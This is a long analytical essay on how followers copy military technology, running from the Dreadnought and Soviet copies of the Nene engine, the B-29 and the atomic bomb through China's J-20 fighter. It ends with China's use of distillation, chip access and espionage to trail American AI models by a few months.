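The idea for a battleship armed almost entirely with the biggest guns again came from abroad. Vittorio Cuniberti, an Italian naval engineer, proposed one in 1903. But Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in 1904, got one built first. Work on *Dreadnought* began in October 1905, and the ship entered service 14 months later, in December 1906, while battleships usually took about three years. Fisher saved time partly by taking gun turrets that the navy had ordered for other ships.

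Most earlier battleships had four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side. Gunners correcting their aim at long range struggled to tell the splashes of different guns apart, and having one size of heavy gun made this easier. An essay from the Hoover Institution attributes the ship's ability to fight at much longer range to its combination of guns, speed and aiming equipment.

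*Dreadnought* was also the first battleship with steam turbines, in which steam spins blades instead of pushing pistons. Turbines could run at high speed for long periods with fewer breakdowns. The ship could make 21 knots, about three more than most older battleships.

Germany began no new battleships between August 1905 and June 1907 while it worked out a response. Its first dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, almost three years after *Dreadnought*. It had twelve 11-inch guns but used piston engines. The first German battleships with turbines arrived in 1912, so the lag was nearly six years if an equivalent ship also had to have turbines.

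When *Nassau* entered service, Britain already had seven dreadnoughts, counting three battlecruisers, which had similar guns but gave up armour for speed. In August 1914 Britain had 29, including nine battlecruisers, and Germany had 17 or 18, including four.

### Did Fisher throw away Britain's lead?

Before 1906 Britain had roughly twice as many modern battleships as Germany. Fisher's critics complained that he had suddenly made this fleet obsolete and let Germany start again almost level. Horowitz's battleship case gives them some support. According to a summary in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the gap between the old and new ships helped Germany gain on Britain after starting behind, because Germany did not have the same burden of replacing or giving up an old fleet.

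Horowitz also finds that dreadnoughts spread much as his theory predicts. A navy with enough money could buy one without knowing how to build it. Brazil, for example, bought two from British shipyards that entered service in 1910.

Fisher's defenders reply that another navy was about to build an all-big-gun battleship. In May 1905, five months before work began on *Dreadnought*, Japan started building *Satsuma*, which was supposed to carry twelve 12-inch guns. Japan could not get enough of them and used smaller guns for most of the ship's main armament. The US Congress had approved two all-big-gun ships that spring, though they did not enter service until 1910. Britain's older battleships would have lost much of their value whichever country finished first.

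This is a good reply to the charge that Fisher destroyed a lead he could have kept, but it doesn't show that Britain had to be first. The navy could have waited for the Americans and outbuilt them, as it had outbuilt the French, and perhaps got a few more years of use from its old fleet. Waiting would have been riskier than in 1858, though, because Germany was a much stronger industrial rival than France had been and had already committed itself to a large fleet.

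Britain's margin over Germany shrank from about two to one in the older ships to about 1.7 to one in dreadnoughts by 1914. Some of that would have happened even without the Dreadnought, because German naval spending was rising. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which connected its Baltic and North Sea bases, to fit the bigger ships, and finished the work only in the summer of 1914.

In the First World War, British dreadnoughts kept the German fleet from breaking the blockade that cut Germany off from overseas trade, even though Britain lost more ships than Germany at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Britain therefore has a fair claim to be both inventor and exploiter of the dreadnought, though the ships mattered more as a threat than in battle. *Dreadnought* itself missed Jutland and sank only one enemy warship, a submarine, during its career.

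### Holding a weapon back

A country that could field a new weapon first may do better not to. Blanken (2017), in *America Needs a New ‘Dreadnought Strategy’*, written with Stephen Rodriguez and Jason Lepore, makes this case, which Blanken and Lepore, an economist, have also set out as a formal model. In words, it goes roughly like this:

1. Fielding a new weapon gives the leader an advantage now, but it also shows rivals what works, and they can copy it for less than it cost to develop.
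2. If the leader is far ahead, its existing weapons are already good enough. It gains little from the new one and loses a lot when others copy it, so it should keep the weapon in reserve and continue its research.
3. When a rival starts to catch up, the leader should field the weapon. The rival has then spent heavily on matching something that no longer matters as much.

The article's main example is the submarine. Submarines, mines and torpedoes gave weaker navies a cheap way to threaten British battleships. In 1901 Sir Arthur Wilson, the admiral responsible for the navy's ship designs, wrote that Britain could not stop others from inventing submarines but could avoid encouraging them. The navy had tested a promising design in about 1879, found that it could work and quietly dropped it. Wilson thought this policy had delayed the submarine by about 20 years. The Admiralty abandoned the policy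 in 1901, soon after Germany began its naval build-up, and by 1914 Britain had more submarines than Germany.

However, Wilson was judging his own policy, and inventors in France and the United States had carried on without British help. A British company built Britain's first modern submarines under licence, using an American design by John Holland. Britain would hardly have needed a foreign design if it had held a secret lead in submarines. It may have slowed the submarine's development a little, but it seems to have fallen behind in the process.

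The strategy depends on secrecy, because it fails if rivals find out about the weapon or invent it themselves. Britain had no such secrecy with submarines, and it could not have held back the dreadnought for long either, since Cuniberti had published the idea and two other navies were working on it. Secrecy hardly mattered for ironclads, because Britain and France both already had the idea and Britain was waiting to see what France did with it.

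The leader also needs enough spare industrial capacity to catch up or pull ahead quickly once it decides to build. Britain had this in both races, as *Royal Oak* and *Dreadnought* showed.

Finally, the leader has to know how far its rival has got. British officials could follow French construction closely, and German law set out the size of the planned fleet, but they still overestimated both. In February 1861 Somerset feared that France would have 16 ironclads by the following summer, but it had only six at the end of 1862. In 1909 the Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly building faster than its published programme, and Parliament agreed to eight dreadnoughts in one year. These mistakes cost money, but if Britain had underestimated a rival while holding a weapon back, it could have lost command of the sea.

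Blanken thinks the United States should have been slower to develop its F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters in the 1990s, when nobody could challenge it in the air. Newer technologies would be harder to hold back. The Victorian navy could largely control what the royal dockyards built, but governments have much less control over commercial work in fields such as AI, where companies decide whether to hold back their strongest models.

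## Jet engines and the atomic bomb: sales, captured equipment and spying

A leading country has more reason to hold a weapon back if its rivals could copy it quickly. In the 1940s the Soviet Union copied three of the most advanced machines of its wartime allies: a British jet engine that it bought, an American bomber that made an emergency landing on its territory, and the atomic bomb, whose design it got from spies. All three cases are well dated, which allows a rough estimate of how much time the copying saved.

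### The Nene engine and the MiG-15

A jet engine compresses air and burns fuel in it. The hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor, then rushes out of the back and pushes the aircraft forward. The turbine blades have to survive great heat at high speed, so a good engine needs special alloys as well as a good design. Britain and Germany each developed jet engines in the 1930s and had jet fighters in service by the summer of 1944. After the war the Soviet Union produced copies of two German engines, but these wore out quickly because wartime Germany had been short of the rare metals needed for heat-resistant parts.

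In the spring of 1946 Moscow asked to buy 20 Rolls-Royce engines. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the British government was deep in debt and wanted Soviet timber. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be making copies in as little as three to five years. At one meeting he exclaimed, "How mad we are!" But the Air Ministry believed that Rolls-Royce could stay well ahead of any customer, and the prime minister, Clement Attlee, approved the sale.

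That December a Soviet delegation toured seven British firms, according to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, a history of the Soviet copies. The delegation included the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan, the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and a metallurgist. In 1947 Britain sold the Soviet Union 25 Nenes, then among the most powerful jet engines in the world, and 30 smaller Derwents. Hansard (1951), the official report of debates in Parliament, records these figures and the responsible minister's statement that the engines were no longer on the secret list when they were sold.

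Bevin's guess was too optimistic. Mikoyan's bureau had designed a fighter, the MiG-15, but had no suitable engine for it until the Nene arrived. The RAF Museum's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis* says a prototype was flying within eight months. Eighteen months after the first delivery, the Soviets were putting exact copies of the Nene into the first production aircraft. By 1950 they had hundreds of MiG-15s and were building more than 200 a month.

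MiG-15s first fought over Korea in November 1950, five months into the war. They were about 100 miles an hour faster than the American F-80, and when they got past the escorts they shot down or damaged a B-29 bomber nearly every time. After heavy losses in October 1951, the US Air Force stopped sending B-29s over north-western Korea by day. The F-86 was the only American fighter as good as the MiG. Its pilots still shot down more aircraft than they lost, probably because they were better trained, and the Americans kept control of the air over the front line. The Soviet Union was therefore only partly an exploiter of the jet fighter. Britain, which had designed the engine, had no fighter of its own in the Korean War that could match the MiG.

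The sale gave the Soviets a finished, reliable engine that they could take apart and test their copies against, but they had to make the alloys, equip the factories and design the aircraft themselves. They also improved the engine. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, told a secret Senate hearing in 1951 that the Soviet version was "superior to any jet engine we have today".

The Soviets would eventually have had a good engine without British help. On May Day 1954, new Soviet jet bombers flew over Moscow with engines that appeared to be far more powerful than the Rolls-Royce Avon, a newer British engine that they had never been able to buy. The seven years between the Nene sale and that parade are an upper limit on the time saved. The true saving was probably much smaller, since a fighter needs less power than a heavy bomber, although making thousands of Nenes must have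 taught Soviet engineers a lot. But even two or three years made a big difference, because the Korean War came in those years.

### The Tu-4, a copy of the B-29

On 29 July 1944 a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Three more soon came down in Soviet territory, one of which crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews as a neutral country should. It later secretly let them escape through Iran, but it kept the bombers. It had earlier asked the Americans for 120 B-29s as military aid and received no reply.

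The B-29 programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The crew sat in pressurised compartments and aimed the guns by remote control, aided by analogue computers. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev, whose own heavy bomber was behind schedule, to copy the B-29 within two years.

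Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, kept another for reference and used the third for test flights. They weighed, measured and photographed each part and worked out what it was made of. The job involved about 900 factories and research institutes and 105,000 drawings. Stalin forbade changes, because altering one part could force changes in others. Tupolev also had personal reasons to obey, since he had already spent years as a prisoner on false charges of treason and Stalin's police chief, Lavrenti Beria, was watching the project. The first copy, the Tu-4, flew on 19 May 1947. When three Tu-4s appeared over Moscow that August, Western observers at first hoped they were the missing B-29s.

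The captured bombers gave Tupolev a complete design that had already worked in war, but not the industry needed to build it. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American thicknesses, so engineers had to choose a slightly thicker or thinner metric sheet for each part. They still kept the aircraft within one per cent of its planned weight. Soviet factories also had to learn to make new plastics, radar equipment and the gun computers. They could use a Soviet engine because they had built American Wright engines under licence for years. Like the Nene, the B-29 was only a little beyond what Soviet industry could already make.

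According to *An American in Moscow*, from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums, the Soviet air force did not expect a home-grown heavy bomber to enter service before the early 1950s. By 1950 its regiments had more than 270 Tu-4s, so copying probably saved two or three years. Copying also modernised the whole Soviet aircraft industry.

But the Tu-4 reached Soviet units about five years after the B-29 first saw combat, when the United States was already replacing the B-29. From Arctic airfields, the Tu-4 could reach most major American cities only on a one-way flight. It would also have been very vulnerable to jet fighters like the MiG-15s that were shooting down B-29s in Korea.

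### What the atomic spies supplied

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium. In a plutonium bomb, explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it until a runaway chain reaction starts, a method called implosion.

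Several spies worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he first passed on secrets. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) adds an engineer, Oscar Seborer, whose role historians had recently uncovered.

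| Date | What happened | Source of the progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Moscow gets a British report that a bomb is feasible | Spies |
| October 1944 | Hall describes implosion and the plutonium bomb | Spies |
| October 1945 | Beria receives a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb | Spies |
| Late 1946 | First Soviet reactor starts up | Soviet work |
| Mid-1948 | First reactor for making plutonium starts up | Soviet work |
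| Mid-1949 | First plutonium metal | Soviet work |
| August 1949 | First test | Both |

*Soviet atomic bomb project*, the source of the reactor and plutonium dates, describes large-scale production of very pure graphite and uranium metal as a major challenge. The biggest problem was uranium ore, since the Soviet Union had no known deposits when the project began. The Soviets fuelled their first reactor with uranium seized from the German bomb project, then mined ore in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, partly with prison labour.

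Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, decided to follow the American route, according to The New York Review of Books' review of David Holloway's history of the project. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria insisted on an exact copy of the American plutonium bomb. Copying it was the safest choice because it was the only design known to work.

Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project cluster around one to two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs alone in November 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Weapons and Warfare gives the same range for Fuchs and Hall together. In *The Khariton version* (1993), Khariton and Smirnov reject the idea that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the Soviet bomb. Yuli Khariton had been the bomb's chief designer and had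 a reputation to defend, as did the retired intelligence officers he was answering.

The dates in the table support a modest estimate of the time saved by spying. Beria had a plan of the bomb almost four years before he had any plutonium, so the stolen design can't have saved all the time needed to design a bomb from scratch. The information was probably more useful for choosing a route and avoiding mistakes. It may also have spared Khariton's team some dangerous experiments to find out how much plutonium a bomb needs, which took the Americans a long time and killed two people. In 1951, two years after testing their copy, the Soviets tested a bomb with half the weight and twice the force of the American original. They could clearly design bombs themselves by then, which also fits a saving of one to two years.

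Stolen information can also mislead. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon, and by 1950 American theorists had found that the main ones were wrong. In 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe told Dean that a Soviet programme based on those ideas would have failed. Edward Teller, who had led the American work on them, was less confident and thought the Soviets might well be ahead.

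### What the American monopoly achieved

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes American officials as obsessed with predicting when another country would build one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need up to 20 years, partly because he believed they had so little uranium. The uranium shortage was their worst problem, but Groves underestimated how hard Stalin would drive people to solve it. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviets tested a bomb, American intelligence agencies still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

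The United States first used its monopoly on the atomic bomb to attack Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The bombings helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much they contributed compared with the Soviet attack on Japan in the same week. The bomb then let the United States cut its forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years, even though the Soviet army in Europe remained much larger. It probably also made Stalin more careful about starting a war.

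The atomic bomb gave the United States very little control over what Stalin did short of war. Communist governments took power across eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviets blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade. The Soviet Union also rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

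The American monopoly on the atomic bomb could have been decisive in a war that the United States was willing to start, but it was poorly suited to bargaining. The United States had few bombs, only nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and the Soviet army could have answered an atomic attack by overrunning western Europe. Truman also had no wish to destroy Soviet cities over a dispute about elections or access roads, and it was hard to believe that he would.

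The United States kept its lead after the first Soviet test ended its monopoly, because the Soviet Union had not yet fielded a bomb. The Soviet Union first dropped an atomic bomb from an aircraft, a Tu-4, on 18 October 1951, so the Soviet lag was about six years, counting from Hiroshima. The United States also had far more bombs until well into the 1960s.

### The case that copying has become harder

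Most scholars of international relations have assumed that followers have an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this was true of weapons in about 1900 and is much less true now. One of the scholars they criticise is Horowitz, who treats hardware as fairly easy to copy and organisation as the hard part.

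Their explanation is growing complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screws that protrude by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

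According to Gilli and Gilli, complexity hurts a copier in two ways:

1. The follower needs more before it can start. It must have laboratories, test equipment, precise machine tools and experienced staff, which together they call absorptive capacity. In 1914 a car factory could switch to aircraft engines, but commercial industry no longer has most of what a stealth fighter needs.
2. The knowledge is harder to obtain. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people have learned it by experience and could not write it down fully even if they tried. It is also spread across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so one spy or defector could supply only a fraction of what they know.

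Their best evidence is the United States' difficulty reproducing its own military technology. In the 1990s and again in 2005 it could not reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Recovering the method took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017 the air force found that restarting production of its F-22 stealth fighter, only six years after stopping it, would cost about $10 billion.

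They also point out that a spy ring gave the Soviet Union details of the quiet propellers on American submarines, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, however, the Soviet Union illegally bought suitable machines from Toshiba in Japan and Kongsberg in Norway. This supports their critics, because it shows that a follower can sometimes buy the capacity it lacks.

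### German battleships and Chinese fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing Germany's copying of HMS *Dreadnought* with China's copying of the F-22. They chose these cases because China had nearly every advantage over Germany, so the usual theory predicts that China would catch up faster.

| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's version in service | 1906 | 2005 |
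| Follower's version in service | 1909 | 2017 |
| Growth of the follower's economy | 88% (1890–1916) | 3,092% (1991–2017) |
| Growth of its military spending | Doubled | From $23 billion to $228 billion a year |
| Access to the leader's technology | Limited, and often ignored | Hacked designs, foreign engines, a crashed American stealth aircraft |
| Result, in their view | Equal or better ships by the First World War | Still inferior in 2019 |

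At Jutland, 2.45 per cent of British heavy shells and 2.3 per cent of German ones hit their targets, which suggests that the two fleets had similar technology. China's J-20 fighter, by contrast, still lacked the engine its designers intended for it. China had spent some $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft from 2010 to 2015, and one engine exploded in a ground test. The J-20 took about 20 years from the start of the project to service, the same as the F-22, so hacking seems to have saved China hardly any time. Gilli and Gilli also put the J-20's cost at only 14 to 20 per cent below the F-22's.

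The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that *Dreadnought* combined parts that already existed, while stealth needed new research. Precision-guided weapons would be a closer match, because they also combine existing technologies, and China has mastered these weapons much better than stealth. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology*, answer that stealth was not China's only difficulty, since it also lagged in engines and aerospace software and had serious trouble with the engine of an older type of fighter, the J-15.

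The answer is fair, but comparing two cases leaves a lot open. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries, with better armour plate than Britain, while China in the 1990s could, without help, build only old Soviet designs. Starting so far behind, China might have taken just as long to catch up even if fighters had been simpler. The comparison does show convincingly that a country can't make up for the lack of an aircraft industry by hacking designs.

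China has since built that industry. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and was making 20 a year. By late 2025 it was making about 120 a year, and the design was much more mature. China also has air-to-air missiles with a longer range than American and European ones. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots flying Chinese fighters shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales with the export version of one of these missiles. RUSI concludes that the West can no longer count on its traditional advantage in the air near China.

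*How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) estimates that China had probably received about 500 J-20s by mid-2026. The United States has 185 F-22s, though it and its allies also have more than a thousand F-35s. The J-20 is now entering service with its intended engine, the WS-15. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* says the WS-15 is more powerful on paper than the F-22's engine but has yet to prove reliable.

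Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly by copying, not that it would fail. The fighter supports their argument well, since its proper engine arrived more than 25 years after the project began. But they also expected the difficulty of copying to help preserve American superiority, and that prediction has held up badly. Once China had the factories and the experience, it could improve its designs and build them in numbers that the United States was not matching. A long lag in the first advanced fighter doesn't imply an equally long one in the next, and China flew two new stealth designs in late 2024.

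### What kind of information shortens the lag

Information saves a follower time only if it helps with the step that is delaying the follower's work. Proof that a weapon works helps a follower that could build it but doubts it is worth the money. Stalin's spies had reported on the bomb since 1941, but he gave the Soviet project unlimited resources only after Hiroshima.

Designs help a country whose industry can almost make the technology already. A working example helps more, because engineers can measure it and test their copies against it. The Soviet Union was already making similar equipment when it got the Nene jet engine and the B-29 bomber, and so was the United States when the Tizard Mission brought it the magnetron. Files on the F-22 were much less useful to China in 2007, when it could not yet make the engine.

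Knowing which of the leader's approaches failed helps a follower choose among several expensive routes, as Kurchatov had to with uranium and plutonium. But if the leader has not yet made the technology work, the follower may copy its mistakes, as with the early ideas for the hydrogen bomb.

Trained people are the best source of a missing skill. The Sempill Mission taught Japanese pilots to fly from carriers, and RUSI reports that former Western aircrew have helped to train Chinese pilots. One instructor can teach a whole squadron, but building a stealth fighter takes teams of specialists who have worked together, which a rival can't easily recruit. A stolen AI model would be unusual because the copy would work as well as the original on suitable computers, even if the thief didn't know how to build the next one.

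## China as a fast follower in military AI

China's best AI models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones in 2026, according to most estimates of the time gap. By comparison, China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service 12 years after the American F-22. But armed forces can have good models and make little use of them, and outsiders know much less about how the Chinese military uses AI than about the models.

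### How far Chinese models trail

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, which its developers set by training it on large amounts of data. The best-known models learn mainly from text. They can answer questions and write programs, and some, called agents, can work through long tasks with little supervision. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model.

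Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, into one index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Several other organisations measured the gap in 2026. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports the result of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also test models. AISI published *How Far Behind the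 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in December.

| 2026 | What they compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model of each country | 2.7% | Stanford, in Caixin Global |
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks | 4–7 months | AISI |
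| October | Best models of each country | About 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily |
| December | Best models of each country | 18 points | Artificial Analysis, in Huxiu |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and a US model on hacking tasks | About 4–5 months | Release dates in AISI |

The percentages are the least useful of these figures. Bloomberg Intelligence called its figure of 3 per cent the lowest on record, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, yet Stanford had found 2.7 per cent in March. The two must be measuring different things. A small difference in scores can also mean a large difference in ability if the test is easy for both models.

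On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from 4 points in January to 18 in December, and Chinese models dropped out of the top ten. Part of the increase came from a new version of the test that gives more weight to complex tasks for agents and to unpublished questions, which developers can't prepare for. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

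China's gap in months has been steadier than its gap in ability. The two can move differently because the same delay produces a bigger difference in ability when progress speeds up. If the best models improve by one point a month, a follower six months behind trails by six points, but if they improve by three points a month, it trails by 18. China may therefore have lost ground in ability during the autumn without falling further behind in time.

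Estimates of the gap in months have problems too. The analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models appear only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose that a Chinese model released in October is better than an American one from March but worse than one from June. The gap is then seven months or four, depending on which American model is used. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines. Nearly all these estimates also cover only released models, and companies usually have stronger ones that they are still testing.

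Hacking is probably the most relevant of these skills to a military. In July, AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. But in a joint British and American test the same month, Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI cautioned that the estimate for Kimi K3 rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about turning software flaws into working attacks.

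The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. Moonshot released it in October, and it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three simulated networks that the British institute had built. Neither model got through the hardest one. Moonshot published the parameters in November, so anyone can now run the model and Moonshot can't withdraw it.

### How the lag stays short

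China can follow American advances in AI most easily through published research. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and Chinese engineers could read the paper as easily as Americans. Americans can read Chinese research too, and Caixin Global credits China with 41 per cent of the top AI papers. American companies now publish much less about how they train their best models, but rivals can still learn what is possible from the products they release. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method.

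Open-weight models transfer more than papers do, because the follower gets a finished model it can retrain. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese military's main research institute, had used an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama to build ChatBIT, a model for military questions. Meta replied that the version was outdated. China has since become the main supplier of strong open-weight models, so foreign ones matter less to it than they did in 2024.

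If a company keeps its parameters secret, rivals can still learn from its model's answers by distillation:

1. Engineers send a strong model large numbers of questions and record the answers, with the reasoning if they can see it.
2. They remove the answers that are wrong or useless.
3. They train their own model to produce similar answers and reasoning.

In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also accused users connected to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. Moonshot has denied building Kimi K3 by distillation. Constantin cites a Reuters report, based on an unnamed person familiar with the company, that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder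 to copy, and that the new safeguards had slowed its work. If the report is right, distillation was saving Moonshot a useful amount of time.

A distilled model is likely to be weakest where its makers asked the teacher model the fewest questions or where the teacher model refused to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor result on hacking. That would make sense, since American companies try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks. The rapid improvement in Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests the weakness was temporary.

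Gilli and Gilli's argument that complex weapons are hard to copy applies only partly to AI, because developers can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a shortcut that has no equivalent for a stealth fighter. The argument applies much better to the chips used to train the models. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, then sold China a slower version, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of these to train the V3 model it released in December 2024. Smugglers brought in other Nvidia chips. In December 2025, American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of them.

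Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad instead of importing them. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3. Under US rules from November 2026, a foreign data centre that receives American chips needs a licence to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. If Moonshot loses all its foreign computing, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more. Z.ai is less exposed because it has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips.

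Chinese companies hire researchers who have skills that published papers don't teach. In 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recruited the long-serving Google researcher Wu Yonghui to lead basic AI research, and the internet company Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. China also trains many of its own researchers, so it depends on returning experts far less than Japan depended on the Sempill Mission. Some information also comes from espionage. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. The stolen files could help a company build a data centre, but the company would still need the chips.

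American companies now use Chinese models as well. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs wrote that companies like the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. They called the trend a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work. The price advantage may not last. Huxiu reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task in the December tests, while a higher-scoring OpenAI model cost $1.01.

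### American models in Chinese military research

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of American models to train their own systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Reuters examined more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, had analysed over 60 of them. Reuters checked these and found about two dozen more.

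The clearest example came from Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks, using summaries of software code written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

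Cheung thinks the researchers wanted the reasoning behind the answers, which is expensive to develop, to put into smaller models they controlled. This is plausible, but both American models in these examples were weak by 2026. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of the three models Anthropic released in March 2024. The examples are better evidence that researchers used cheap, available tools than that China acquired the best American technology.

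The drone examples are even less conclusive. One paper described a small image-processing model that would let a drone help choose targets after it lost contact with its operator. Another tested target recognition in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Both used distillation to shrink a large model so that it could run on small computers, as engineers commonly do with their own models. AsiaOne does not connect either paper to an American model.

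A research paper does not show that any military unit has the system it describes, or that the system works outside a laboratory. Reuters and Cheung were looking for distillation, so we can't use their collection to estimate how much of Chinese military AI depends on it. But they showed that military researchers in several institutions use the technique, and that at least some got around the American companies' restrictions.

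### What "intelligentized" warfare means

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gives it modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. "Informatization" connects them to sensors and headquarters through networks. "Intelligentization" adds AI to the whole system. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards informatization, with "intelligent warfare" on the horizon. The PLA wants to complete its modernisation by 2035.

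PLA writers expect AI to change each step of an operation. Software would combine reports from satellites, drones and radars, pick out targets and predict the enemy's actions. It would then suggest plans and test them in simulations. A commander would choose a plan, and unmanned weapons would carry out much of it. The side that completed this cycle faster would keep the other reacting to events that were already over. Dowding's system, which got a radar report to a fighter squadron in four minutes, was an early version of the same idea.

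The PLA combines this with an older concept, "system destruction", which means disabling the networks, headquarters and supplies that hold an enemy force together, without having to destroy all of it. Some authors also want to use AI to influence the judgement and morale of enemy leaders.

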